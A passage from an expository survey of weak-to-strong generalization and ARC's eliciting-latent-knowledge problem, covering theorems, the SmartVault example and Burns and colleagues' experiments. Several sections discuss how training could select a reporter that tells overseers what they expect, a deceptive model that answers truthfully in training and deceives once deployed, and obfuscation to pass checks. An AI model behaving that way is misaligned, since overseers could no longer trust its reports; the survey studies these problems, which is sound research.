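Here α is the supervisor's error rate, the weak error is how often the student disagrees with the labels, and *r* is the share of inputs on which the student's answer changes between neighbours. The theorem also requires α to be below one half and the student to fit the labels reasonably well. If *c* is zero, the first two terms give only the obvious bound, the weak error plus α. If *c* is close to 1, the bound can be well below α, which means the student has corrected some of the supervisor's mistakes. A more general version requires only that the student's answer on most inputs match its answer on most of their neighbours.

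Lang and colleagues checked this on real reviews by training a linear classifier on a pretrained text representation, using labels from the two-word rule. The neighbours came from a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. The table gives the worst result from five training runs, with bounds from a slightly tighter version of the theorem.

| True class | Expansion | Rule's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
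|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. Average accuracy would have hidden this difference. The student also classified reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. A second theorem covers unlabelled inputs that have enough labelled neighbours. The theorem is close to a formal account of easy-to-hard generalization, except that some of the supervisor's labels may be wrong.

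The student's representation matters as much as the labels. A classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce the rule perfectly, including its mistakes, and be useless on reviews with neither word.

The junior code reviewer's mistakes may have few correctly labelled neighbours. If the reviewer misses every flaw that spans two modules, renaming the variables or reordering the functions produces another insecure program that they also label "secure". Expansion is then close to zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem is more likely to help when the mistakes depend on superficial details, such as when a reviewer trusts any function with "safe" in its name.

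*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and traces the correction to "overlap" points. These points contain both a pattern that the weak supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can use. The supervisor labels them well because of the easy pattern, and the student can learn the harder pattern from them and apply it to other points.

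### Passing on a concept instead of the answers

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about training directly on weak labels. They treat the strong model as a mixture of *K* concepts, which might be personas or ways of answering. Concept *k* has a prior weight α*ₖ* and answers an input *x* with β*ₖ* · *x* plus noise, where the vectors β*ₖ* are at right angles to one another. The developer wants the model to use one concept, *k\**. The supervisor uses this concept but executes it badly, either adding extra random noise to correct answers or using a distorted vector β*ʷ* in place of the right one.

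Their running example is teaching a model to talk like a pirate. They asked Falcon-7B, a small model, who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, and told it to answer as a pirate. It replied in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman, so the label has the right concept but a wrong fact.

In this model, naive fine-tuning fits a vector to the weak labels while pulling it with strength η towards the strong model's starting average. If the supervisor has a distorted vector, Somerstep and colleagues prove that the student's expected error is at least

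[1/(1+η)]² ε²_weak + [η/(1+η)]² ε²_start + η(1 − α*ₖ*\*)(1 − β*ₖ*\* · β*ʷ*) / (1+η)²,

where ε²_weak and ε²_start are the squared biases of the supervisor and of the untrained strong model. With no pull, the student inherits the supervisor's bias. With a very strong pull, it stays where it started. Anything in between averages two wrong models, and more data doesn't help. If the labels have only random noise, the student can reach the truth with η = 0, although it needs more labels than it would if they were clean.

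This result is consistent with Charikar and colleagues' theorem, though it appears to contradict it. Here the student can learn any vector, including the supervisor's, so with no pull its misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain. The lower bound rules out a student that reaches the truth, but not one that beats its supervisor by averaging.

Somerstep and colleagues propose refining the labels first:

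1. Put some weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt.
2. Ask the strong model to answer each of the remaining training questions again.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on these new answers.

The prompt examples only have to tell the strong model which concept to use, and the strong model then supplies the content itself. After seeing pirate-style examples, GPT-3.5 answered the Billy the Kid question as a pirate and correctly named Paul Newman. With *n* prompt examples and *m* refined labels, the theorem bounds the student's error, up to a constant, by

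*d*σ²/*m* + Σ (α*ₖ*/α*ₖ*\*) e^(−*n*ρ),

where *d* is the number of input dimensions, σ² is the strong model's own noise and the sum covers all the wrong concepts. The second term has the form of case A. The ratio α*ₖ*/α*ₖ*\* is the prior odds against the right concept, and each further example shrinks those odds by a constant factor. For a supervisor with a distorted vector, the rate ρ is (β*ₖ*\* · β*ʷ*)²/36σ², so halving the supervisor's overlap with the truth means that four times as many examples are necessary.

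Case B cannot occur here because Somerstep and colleagues assume that the supervisor's distorted vector is at right angles to every wrong concept. This means the supervisor's errors never resemble something else the strong model might be doing. A strong model with a concept for "what this supervisor would write" would violate the assumption. The prompt examples would fit that concept best, so refinement would put the supervisor's mistakes back into the labels. A human simulator is one such concept. The proof also assumes that the strong model treats the prompt examples as independent draws, which the researchers concede is a strong assumption.

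The paper's tests fit the trade-off in the theorem. In one test, GPT-4o-mini learned to talk like a pirate from labels by Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4o then graded its answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Refinement scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style. Another version, which paired each weak answer in the training data with the strong model's own ordinary answer, acts like a larger η. It scored 7.9 for content but only 2.4 for style. On mathematics problems, training GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on weak answers often made it substantially worse than it was before this training.

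Somerstep and colleagues therefore argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student also outperforms the strong model as it was before it was trained on weak labels. PGR leaves out this comparison, so a student could have a positive PGR after losing much of its original ability. The objection matters most for models like GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had already been post-trained and so had more ability to lose than a base model that had never learned to answer questions.

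### Gains with nothing to elicit

In the theorems so far, the student has something useful before it sees any weak labels, such as a good representation or a stock of concepts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a student can outperform the teacher whose labels it trains on even without this head start. Both teacher and student are two-layer networks in which the bottom layer's random weights stay fixed and training adjusts only the top layer. The student has many more units than the teacher, but it has no pretraining and therefore no latent knowledge to elicit.

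Training has to stop early because, in this setting, a wide student trained by gradient descent learns the true function before it learns most of the errors in the narrow teacher's labels. If training continues for long enough, the student learns those errors too.

A student that beats its supervisor therefore isn't necessarily using knowledge it already had. The Bayesian account still applies, but the prior comes from the network's size and structure rather than pretraining. So a positive PGR supports step 4 of the argument about cheap labels, but not necessarily step 1.

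Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's error, with both measured as a fraction of the error from always answering zero. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's could be as low as 0.0075, but if the teacher's error is 0.5, the student's can't be below about 0.19. This limit doesn't apply to a student that starts from a pretrained model, so pretraining may allow larger gains, particularly when the teacher is poor.

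*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) proves that students can attain this squared rate when the networks use ReLU units, a common type, and the target function is made of a single type of wave pattern on a sphere. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related method and finds settings where the student's error falls as fast as any method could make it fall as the amount of data grows, even though the teacher's error doesn't fall at all.

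Even when each label is almost uninformative, its very small signal can be enough if something else makes the right answer easy to find, as in case A. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* studies classification with labels that come close to random guesses as the problem grows. Depending on the setting, the student either generalizes successfully or ends up guessing too.

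According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier proofs that the student outperforms its teacher rely on giving the student more capacity, regularizing it more heavily or differently, or stopping its training early. Regularization penalizes some kinds of solution, and both it and early stopping keep the student from copying its teacher too closely. A developer with a real language model would have to decide how much of either to use, and the best choice depends on label errors the developer can't see.

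### What pretraining adds

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that pretraining is essential. In their model, the right answer depends on how far an input lies along one direction in a high-dimensional space. The supervisor's direction is partly right. They represent pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most, which may be close to the one that determines the right answer.

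Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the correct one. Even with correct labels, it learns essentially nothing about the difficult functions that Yao and colleagues consider when the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions. With good enough pretraining, the student starts in a region around the truth where the average training step moves it closer, despite the supervisor's errors. Its error falls until it reaches a floor. Part of this floor comes from the learning rate, and the rest is 2φ²/μ², where φ measures how far the weak labels distort the training steps and μ measures the strength of the pull towards the truth. A smaller learning rate doesn't reduce the second part.

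The theorem proves less than the paper's framing suggests. If the supervisor lies outside the region, the student ends up closer to the truth than the supervisor. But if the supervisor lies inside it, the paper's inequality implies that the floor is at least twice the supervisor's squared distance from the truth, so the theorem can't show that the student improves on the supervisor. In the paper's simulations, students with good pretraining quickly outperformed the supervisor but fell back towards its level when trained for too long.

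Yao and colleagues also tested the idea on language models saved at many points during pretraining, 154 for Pythia-6.9B and 317 for OLMo-7B. The supervisors were models with about 1 billion parameters, which labelled which of two responses was more helpful or harmless. Students built on Pythia's first 15 or so checkpoints did not outperform their supervisor. Later checkpoints did better, until the improvement levelled off. The students' performance also correlated with how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the pretrained model (R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness). The students were themselves linear classifiers on top of the frozen model, which makes this correlation less surprising.

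These results don't refute Medvedev and colleagues. Yao and colleagues accept that students without pretraining can outperform their teachers under specific assumptions, and limit their own claim to how the effect reliably arises in language models. Their proof assumes that the target function is too hard to learn from scratch with the available data, whereas the random feature networks Medvedev and colleagues study can learn their targets from scratch.

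Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come closest to formalizing the idea that labels select from what pretraining has supplied. They model a reward as a sum of contributions from several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a subspace with *s* dimensions, but hasn't identified the direction itself. A weak model specialized in one task supplies the labels. Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of examples the strong model needs to find the right direction grows as *s*^(3/2), apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the full number of input dimensions. For *s* = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples whether the input has ten thousand dimensions or a million. The strong model also keeps what it learned about other tasks if enough of its units are devoted to them,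 whereas ordinary fine-tuning in this setting can destroy knowledge of tasks that resemble the target.

The theorem supports the claim that selection takes little training, but only if the weak model's error is at most about 1/√*s*, or roughly 10% for *s* = 100, ignoring constants. It also doesn't guarantee that the student's error in finding the direction will be lower than the weak model's. Awano and Suzuki therefore prove that a strong model can pick up a task from a weaker one with little training and without forgetting the rest of what it knows, but not that it will do the task better than its supervisor.

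## Why human labels may select a prediction of the human

Somerstep and colleagues prove that refined labels work, assuming that the model does not act as a human simulator, which predicts what the human would say instead of reporting what the model knows. That assumption is doubtful when the supervisor is a person and the model learned to write from human text. Christiano and colleagues argue that training may produce a human simulator even if every label is correct.

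### A diamond and a camera

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with so many sensors and devices that its owner needs an AI to run it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for plans whose videos they would approve of.

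The video ends with what looks like the diamond on its pedestal whether a plan protects the diamond, swaps it for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. Extra cameras would help, but a clever enough plan could fool all of them. However, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict what a tampered camera will show. The owner therefore attaches a reporter, a second output that uses this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and trains it on people's answers.

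To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend directly on which and probabilities describing how. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad".

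The direct translator searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond, sets the human's variable to match, and answers from that. The human simulator works only from the actions and the predicted video, as a person watching would. Here is how the two would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?":

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
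|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the robber | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The robber fakes the picture, then takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

As with the insecure programs earlier, the simulator and the translator give different answers only in the case that fools the human, and there the label matches the simulator's answer. If the simulator predicts the human perfectly, no label can favour the translator, because the label is the human's conclusion.

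Training also favours some kinds of model over others, either through an explicit penalty or because the process finds some solutions more easily. Suppose the translator incurs a penalty R_T and the simulator a penalty R_S. There are *n* labels, a share *e* of them are wrong, and contradicting a label costs *c*. If the predictor is always right about the diamond, the translator's total cost is *cne* + R_T, and the simulator's is R_S. The translator has the lower total only if

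*c* · *n* · *e* < R_S − R_T.

If people make any systematic errors, enough labels will make the left side larger than the right, just as the labels in case B eventually erased the student's head start. If the simulator's penalty is no larger than the translator's, training won't favor the translator even with perfect labels. Christiano and colleagues mostly set *e* to zero and look for a way to make the right side positive.

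### Better answers from people

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests ideas in a game between two roles. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training produces a bad reporter. The breaker has to show that the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a question it understands, even though the predictor has the information to answer correctly. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely.

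In the simplest proposal, people label only scenes they understand, and the model has to generalize from these easy scenes to harder ones. The breaker objects that training could produce the human simulator instead of the translator, since both fit the labels equally well on every scene people understand. The builder therefore tries to get correct labels for scenes that would fool an observer.

One way to catch a reporter that simulates a human observer is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to trick the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the same answer, which contradicts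 the operator's label.

The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough human, who checks all one hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter fits the operator's labels as well as the translator does. It would still miss an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a physical effect unknown to humans.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people more about the world, so that they understand such attacks too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and competent. Even so, the assistants may need too much computation, because learning to explain something can take much more computation than learning to predict it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as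 it does. If the builder can use only a little more computation than the predictor needs, people will still not understand everything that the predictor does.

The builder finally tries searching directly for the change in people's understanding that would most improve their predictions. But the best model of the world may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video very well and still not know how to answer the question about the diamond. This difference between two sets of concepts is called an ontology mismatch. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short introduction to the full report, describes mapping between the AI's model and the human's as the core difficulty.

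Better labels still help, because a reporter that simulates a better-informed person makes fewer mistakes. But whenever the labels improve, the reporter can simulate the better labeller. The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas. It said in the announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"), that it suspected nobody could solve the problem with better data alone. It expected a solution to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

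### Penalties for the simulator

The other proposals try to raise R_S, the cost of being a simulator.

Penalizing complexity doesn't reliably rule out the simulator, because the translator is more complex when the predictor is large enough. The translator needs only definitions of the concepts in the question, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people think. But the translator's size depends on the predictor's Bayes net, and the simulator's depends on the human's. If the predictor represents a room as atoms and the question is how many people are in it, the translator has to get from atoms to molecules, then to solid objects, and finally to people.

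Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The translator must store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator uses the human's rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is simpler than the translator if the objects are large enough.

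A penalty on computation time is harder to defeat. The simulator has to work out what a human would conclude for every question, whereas the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning. The breaker points out that the reasoning people need for the training questions may be easy, so simulating it would take a fixed, modest amount of computation. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, even looking up an answer could take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever set of questions that would keep the translator faster. They say this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones.

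The builder can also penalize a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the finished video, but the translator can stop as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The breaker imagines a robber who fakes the camera picture first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it predicts whether the robber will take it. The penalty therefore favors a reporter that stops at that point and answers "yes".

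Another proposal is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors. The simulator would work with almost any predictor because it needs only a video, while the translator works only with the predictor whose variables it was trained to read. But a simulator could check that it is attached to the expected predictor and produce nonsense if it isn't. A similar trick defeats some of the proposals that the Alignment Research Center discusses in *ELK prize results*. These would test a reporter by how much it helps with other tasks that involve predicting people. The simulator could be so obfuscated that its knowledge of people is useless for those tasks, and it would then look no different from a translator.

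Finally, the builder can look for contradictions between answers. If the same tampering occurs in two nearly identical scenes but people can see it in only one, a simulator reports it in that scene and denies it in the other, which ought to look suspicious. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the consistency checks. If no false set of answers could pass, the checks would establish the truth on their own, and Christiano and colleagues doubt that any checks are that strong. They also say their argument here is far from watertight.

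These counterexamples don't prove that the problem has no solution. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. In one round of the prize contest, the Alignment Research Center assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 for proposals from eight of those people. An entry could win by forcing the breaker to find a new counterexample, so the prizes are evidence of new ideas but not of a solution.

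### What selection can choose from

The argument does not dispute step 2 of the case for cheap labels, because the translator and the simulator could both be among the behaviours that post-training selects from.

A model pretrained on human text is well placed to simulate people. Knowing what code reviewers tend to miss, for example, helps it predict their comments. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor will already have a good model of human behaviour, and they think a reporter trained jointly with it will almost inevitably reuse that model. Their argument doesn't depend on this, because training can select a reporter that simulates the human even if that reporter has to learn about people from scratch. For a language model, though, reuse is the more realistic version of the worry.

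It also complicates step 3. One bit of information is enough to choose between a model that reports the truth and a simulator that predicts the labeller. Correct human labels fit both, so even a million of them wouldn't provide that bit, and wrong labels favour the simulator.

Elicitation needs so few labels because fine-tuning reuses what pretraining put into the model. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to learn from little data, so that there are fewer chances for error, but they warn against speeding up its learning by sharing parameters with the predictor, since that could favour the simulator. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model shares nearly all its parameters. So if a model learns a task from a few dozen labels, that doesn't show whether it has learned to report what it knows or to predict what the human would say.

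A cheaper labeller makes this worse in one respect, because a junior reviewer is wrong about more programs than an expert. But the mistakes might also help, which the SmartVault example doesn't show. If they are so unusual that pretraining never taught the model to predict them, the simulator has to learn to predict this labeller from the labels, which raises R_S. A labeller who makes common mistakes is more dangerous, since the model may need little information from the labels to imitate them.

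### Simulating the labeller is not the same as lying

If a human simulator gives the answer that the diamond is safe after a theft, the answer is false even though the predictor has the information to give a true one. The simulator needn't be lying, because a liar says something false in order to make somebody believe it, and the simulator can give its answer without that aim. The answer is an accurate prediction of what a person would say, and the simulator may never use the predictor's information about the diamond.

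A model that simulates the labeller and one that tries to deceive the labeller also respond differently to better oversight. If the labeller learns to recognize a new kind of tampering, the simulator will start to report it. The deceptive model would look for another kind that the labeller can't recognize. Because its answers serve an aim of its own, it could also answer every training question truthfully and deceive people only once it was in use.

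Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the simulator because it is the simpler problem, but they expect a solution to work in the other case too. In both cases, an honest model and a dishonest one fit the training data equally well, so the developer needs something that makes training favor the honest one. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to give false answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), for example, introduces models fine-tuned to make systematic errors. Such a model may know the truth and report something else without intending to deceive.

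### The worst-case standard

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one possible world where it fails. Many of these worlds are strange, with predictors of unlimited size and thieves who never leave a clue. The prize contest was stricter, because entries had to work in a world with all the known difficulties at once, unless the entrant could show that some were impossible or incompatible. So the report gives no estimate of how often training on human labels produces a simulator. It even calls the simplest proposal plausible at first sight, because the most natural approach for a model that already understands a scene may be to translate that understanding into words.

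They set such a demanding standard because a method that works only while people can outsmart the AI might stop working soon after the AI overtakes them, perhaps with little warning. They also think worst-case problems may be easier to study, since a researcher can reject a bad idea on paper faster than they could build it.

For cheap labels, however, much of the argument holds without the worst case. The strange worlds show that training could select the simulator even with perfect labels. When labels contain systematic errors, the simulator fits them better than the translator does in ordinary worlds too, including one where a junior reviewer labels programs. Whether training then selects the simulator depends on how many labels there are and how strongly training favours the translator. Those are empirical questions, and experiments that vary the pattern of label errors can measure how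 far students imitate their supervisors.

### Whether truth is the more natural concept

Some researchers expect the translator to be simpler than the report suggests. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, hypothesizes that most of the detail in any part of the world has no effect on anything far away, and that very different kinds of learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries of what remains. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, a diamond contains an enormous number of atoms, but its position and shape capture nearly everything about them that affects anything across the room. If the hypothesis is right, a good predictor will have something close to a variable for the diamond. The translator then only has to read that variable, while the simulator still has to model a person.

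Christiano and colleagues accept that language models may use mostly human concepts, and they consider it unlikely that an AI would differ from us by using concepts from some deeper physics. They worry more about a messy mismatch, in which parts of a model's computation have no short explanation in any terms. Even Wentworth, the leading advocate of natural abstractions, doesn't take it for granted that human and AI concepts correspond. His "pointers problem", which Christiano and colleagues cite as an earlier description of a similar problem, is that people care about things in their own picture of the world, and these may not correspond to anything in an AI's picture.

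The hypothesis makes R_T smaller, so the translator can tolerate more label errors. But it doesn't reduce the errors, so with enough of them the simulator would still fit better. The hypothesis also applies to concepts other than the truth. For a model trained only to predict what people write, "what a person would say about this" may be at least as natural a concept as "what is the case".

The reply also works better for some questions than for others. It works better for questions about a diamond, because a diamond is a physical object with effects that any observer would have to track. Whether a program is secure depends on everything an attacker could do with it, and a model that only had to predict text might never have needed to work that out. Which of two answers is more helpful depends partly on the person asking, so the truth is harder to separate from the human's opinion.

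### Asking only what people can answer

A developer could also reduce *e* directly by using labels only where people are reliable. Christiano and colleagues think this part of the problem is more tractable than the tie between the two reporters, and they suggest several methods:

- Penalize an answer only if a person is confident that some other answer is better, so that arbitrary details of people's answers don't count against the translator.
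- Train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, and leave the question out if this makes them unsure.
- Find the few labels that do most to push the reporter towards simulation, then check them again or discard them.

They suggest that if 10,000 labels are enough to train the translator, the error rate should be well below one in 10,000. If training takes a billion labels, the rate might have to be one in a billion, which they don't regard as extraordinary for questions where people are confident and have help spotting mistakes. By comparison, the junior reviewer in the earlier example misjudged 200 of 1,000 programs. Labels accurate enough to meet these standards come from careful people with expensive help, so with this reply one can still claim that few labels suffice, but not that inaccurate ones do.

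Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* argues that even if a language model's training answers contain no mistakes, training doesn't favor telling the truth over telling people what they think is true, so the model could learn either. Friedl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, offer formal proofs of a negative result that they say holds even with perfect feedback during training.

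The coin flip is probably too pessimistic, because real training always favors one of two solutions that fit equally well. In the comments on a review of *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper on finding what a model knows without labels, one reader calls the search for correct feedback in every training situation a red herring. The reader doubts that such feedback would be enough and believes it isn't necessary. This is consistent with the inequality, since a strong enough preference for the translator would outweigh a few errors. Christiano and colleagues agree that such a preference would put a developer in a very good position, but nobody has shown that ordinary fine-tuning has it.

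It is also hard in practice for labellers to leave out the questions they would get wrong, because they have to recognize them first. A junior reviewer who is unsure about a long program can skip it, but has no reason to hesitate over a program whose flaw spans two harmless-looking modules.

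## Experiments in which weak models train strong ones

Burns and colleagues ran experiments with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They used base models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset. Pretraining the largest model took roughly ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

The small model learned each task from correct labels. A developer with that many correct labels would train the strong model on them directly. Burns and colleagues used the labels only to make the small model a stand-in for a person who understands the task but makes some mistakes.

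### Results with naive fine-tuning

The first experiments used naive fine-tuning, which trains the student on the weak labels with the ordinary loss and no added method. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but the share of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

The students did best on 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as science, ethics and common sense. The researchers turned them all into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, so random guessing would get about 50% right. Even when the supervisor was very weak and the student far larger, students recovered more than 20% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The share rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%.

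Results were mixed on chess puzzles, where the model reads the moves of a game and has to give the best next move. Students recovered almost none of the performance gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% of it when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, the opposite of the trend on the language datasets.

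Students did worst at reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On data that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was nearly as large. This weakens the case for cheap labels, because comparisons between replies are the labels a developer would want from a cheaper supervisor.

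The "correct" answers in reward modelling are human judgements, so a student that perfectly predicted the human judges would get every question right. The task can therefore show whether a student imitates the small model, but it can't distinguish a student that reports what is true from one that predicts what people would say.

A positive PGR also doesn't necessarily mean that training improved the strong model. The models had seen chess games in pretraining, and some students trained by much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did before fine-tuning. Somerstep and colleagues' objection that PGR leaves out the strong model's performance before training therefore applies to the founding experiment too.

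### Letting the student disagree

The most successful of the added methods changes the loss so that a student can stick to its own answer when the label contradicts it. Burns and colleagues call the extra term an auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question *x*, the full loss is

L(*f*) = (1 − α) · CE(*f*(*x*), *f*_w(*x*)) + α · CE(*f*(*x*), *f̂*_t(*x*)).

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability the student assigns to "yes", and *f*_w(*x*) is the probability the supervisor assigns to it. *f̂*_t(*x*) is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if *f*(*x*) is above a threshold *t* and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, which is small when two sets of probabilities agree, and α sets the weight on the student's own answer.

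The loss is equivalent to training on a blend of the two answers. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. With α at 0.75, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the target is

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825.

Naive fine-tuning would pull the student down from 0.8 towards 0.3, but the blended target pushes it up slightly. Training starts with α, the weight on the student's own predictions, at zero and raises it over the first fifth of the run, so the weak labels alone set the initial direction.

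At the widest gap between supervisor and student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student came close to the ceiling even with the smallest supervisor. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for naive fine-tuning: GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap with labels from a GPT-2-level model.

This is roughly what we should expect if labels only have to point at the right behaviour. But the loss rewards confidence in wrong answers as much as in right ones, so it helps only if the student's own predictions are mostly right by the time α is large.

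The confidence loss performed slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students. It also helped little or did harm when the supervisor was nearly as capable as the student, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. Another weakness is the threshold, which Burns and colleagues set so that exactly half of each batch of examples counts as "yes". That matches their datasets because they had balanced them, but a developer would have to estimate the right proportion from the weak labels. The researchers consider this balancing practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

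"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested bootstrapping on chess puzzles. In bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for a larger one still, and so on up to the strongest student. The experiment used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles for each step. As the student grew, accuracy levelled off with naive fine-tuning but kept rising with bootstrapping. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all in reward modelling. That makes sense, because naive fine-tuning did not get worse on those tasks as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less to gain from training in stages.

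For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without telling it which replies people preferred. This generative fine-tuning is meant to make the relevant concepts more salient before the student sees any labels. It raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model given the same extra training. However, some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned what good replies look like from the text itself.

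Burns and colleagues also found no real improvement from stronger regularization, from training only a small set of added parameters, or from training the student to answer rephrased questions consistently. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping when around 70% to 80% were correct. No method worked on all three kinds of task.

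### Signs that the student already knew the answer

If weak labels elicit knowledge rather than teach it, other ways of eliciting the same knowledge should also work. On seven of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of training the model. Small models did poorly, but the largest were competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks, even though five labels are far too few to teach a model science or ethics.

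This supports the first three steps of the argument for cheap labels, but it makes the weak labels' success less impressive. If five examples are enough, this knowledge was already easy to elicit, and the results may provide little evidence about knowledge that is harder to elicit.

Prompting with five weak labels also worked less well than prompting with five correct ones. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, all five labels will be correct only about 17% of the time. According to research that Lin and colleagues cite, examples in a prompt matter mainly for their style and format, but on these tasks their accuracy mattered too. For the largest students, prompting with weak labels matched or beat naive fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better than either.

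Burns and colleagues nonetheless concentrate on fine-tuning. They reason that prompting encourages a model to predict a useful kind of human text, whereas fine-tuning encourages it to output what it knows, however it learned it. Fine-tuning would do this if it produced a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, but it could also produce a human simulator, which matches the labels by predicting what a human would say.

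Another experiment looked inside the student. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. The researchers trained probes with correct labels on the last layer before the output and averaged the results over several language datasets:

| What they trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, correct labels | 72% |
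| Model fine-tuned on weak labels, then probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Model fine-tuned on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels before probing closed 60% of the difference between probing the base model and fine-tuning it fully. This combination was also noticeably more accurate than the naive students' answers. So after training on partly wrong labels, the student's activations held information about the right answer that its output did not use. The probe should not have found this information so easily if the student had lacked the knowledge to correct its supervisor.

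A developer without correct labels could not train such a probe, so the result is evidence about the student but doesn't give developers a method they can use. It also doesn't show how much the weak labels contributed. Any fine-tuning on a task's questions might make the relevant concepts easier to detect with a probe, and the comparison did not include a model fine-tuned on shuffled labels to test this.

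Yao and colleagues found that students built from early pretraining checkpoints failed, which also suggests that the student draws on knowledge from pretraining.

### Answers that were already in the training data

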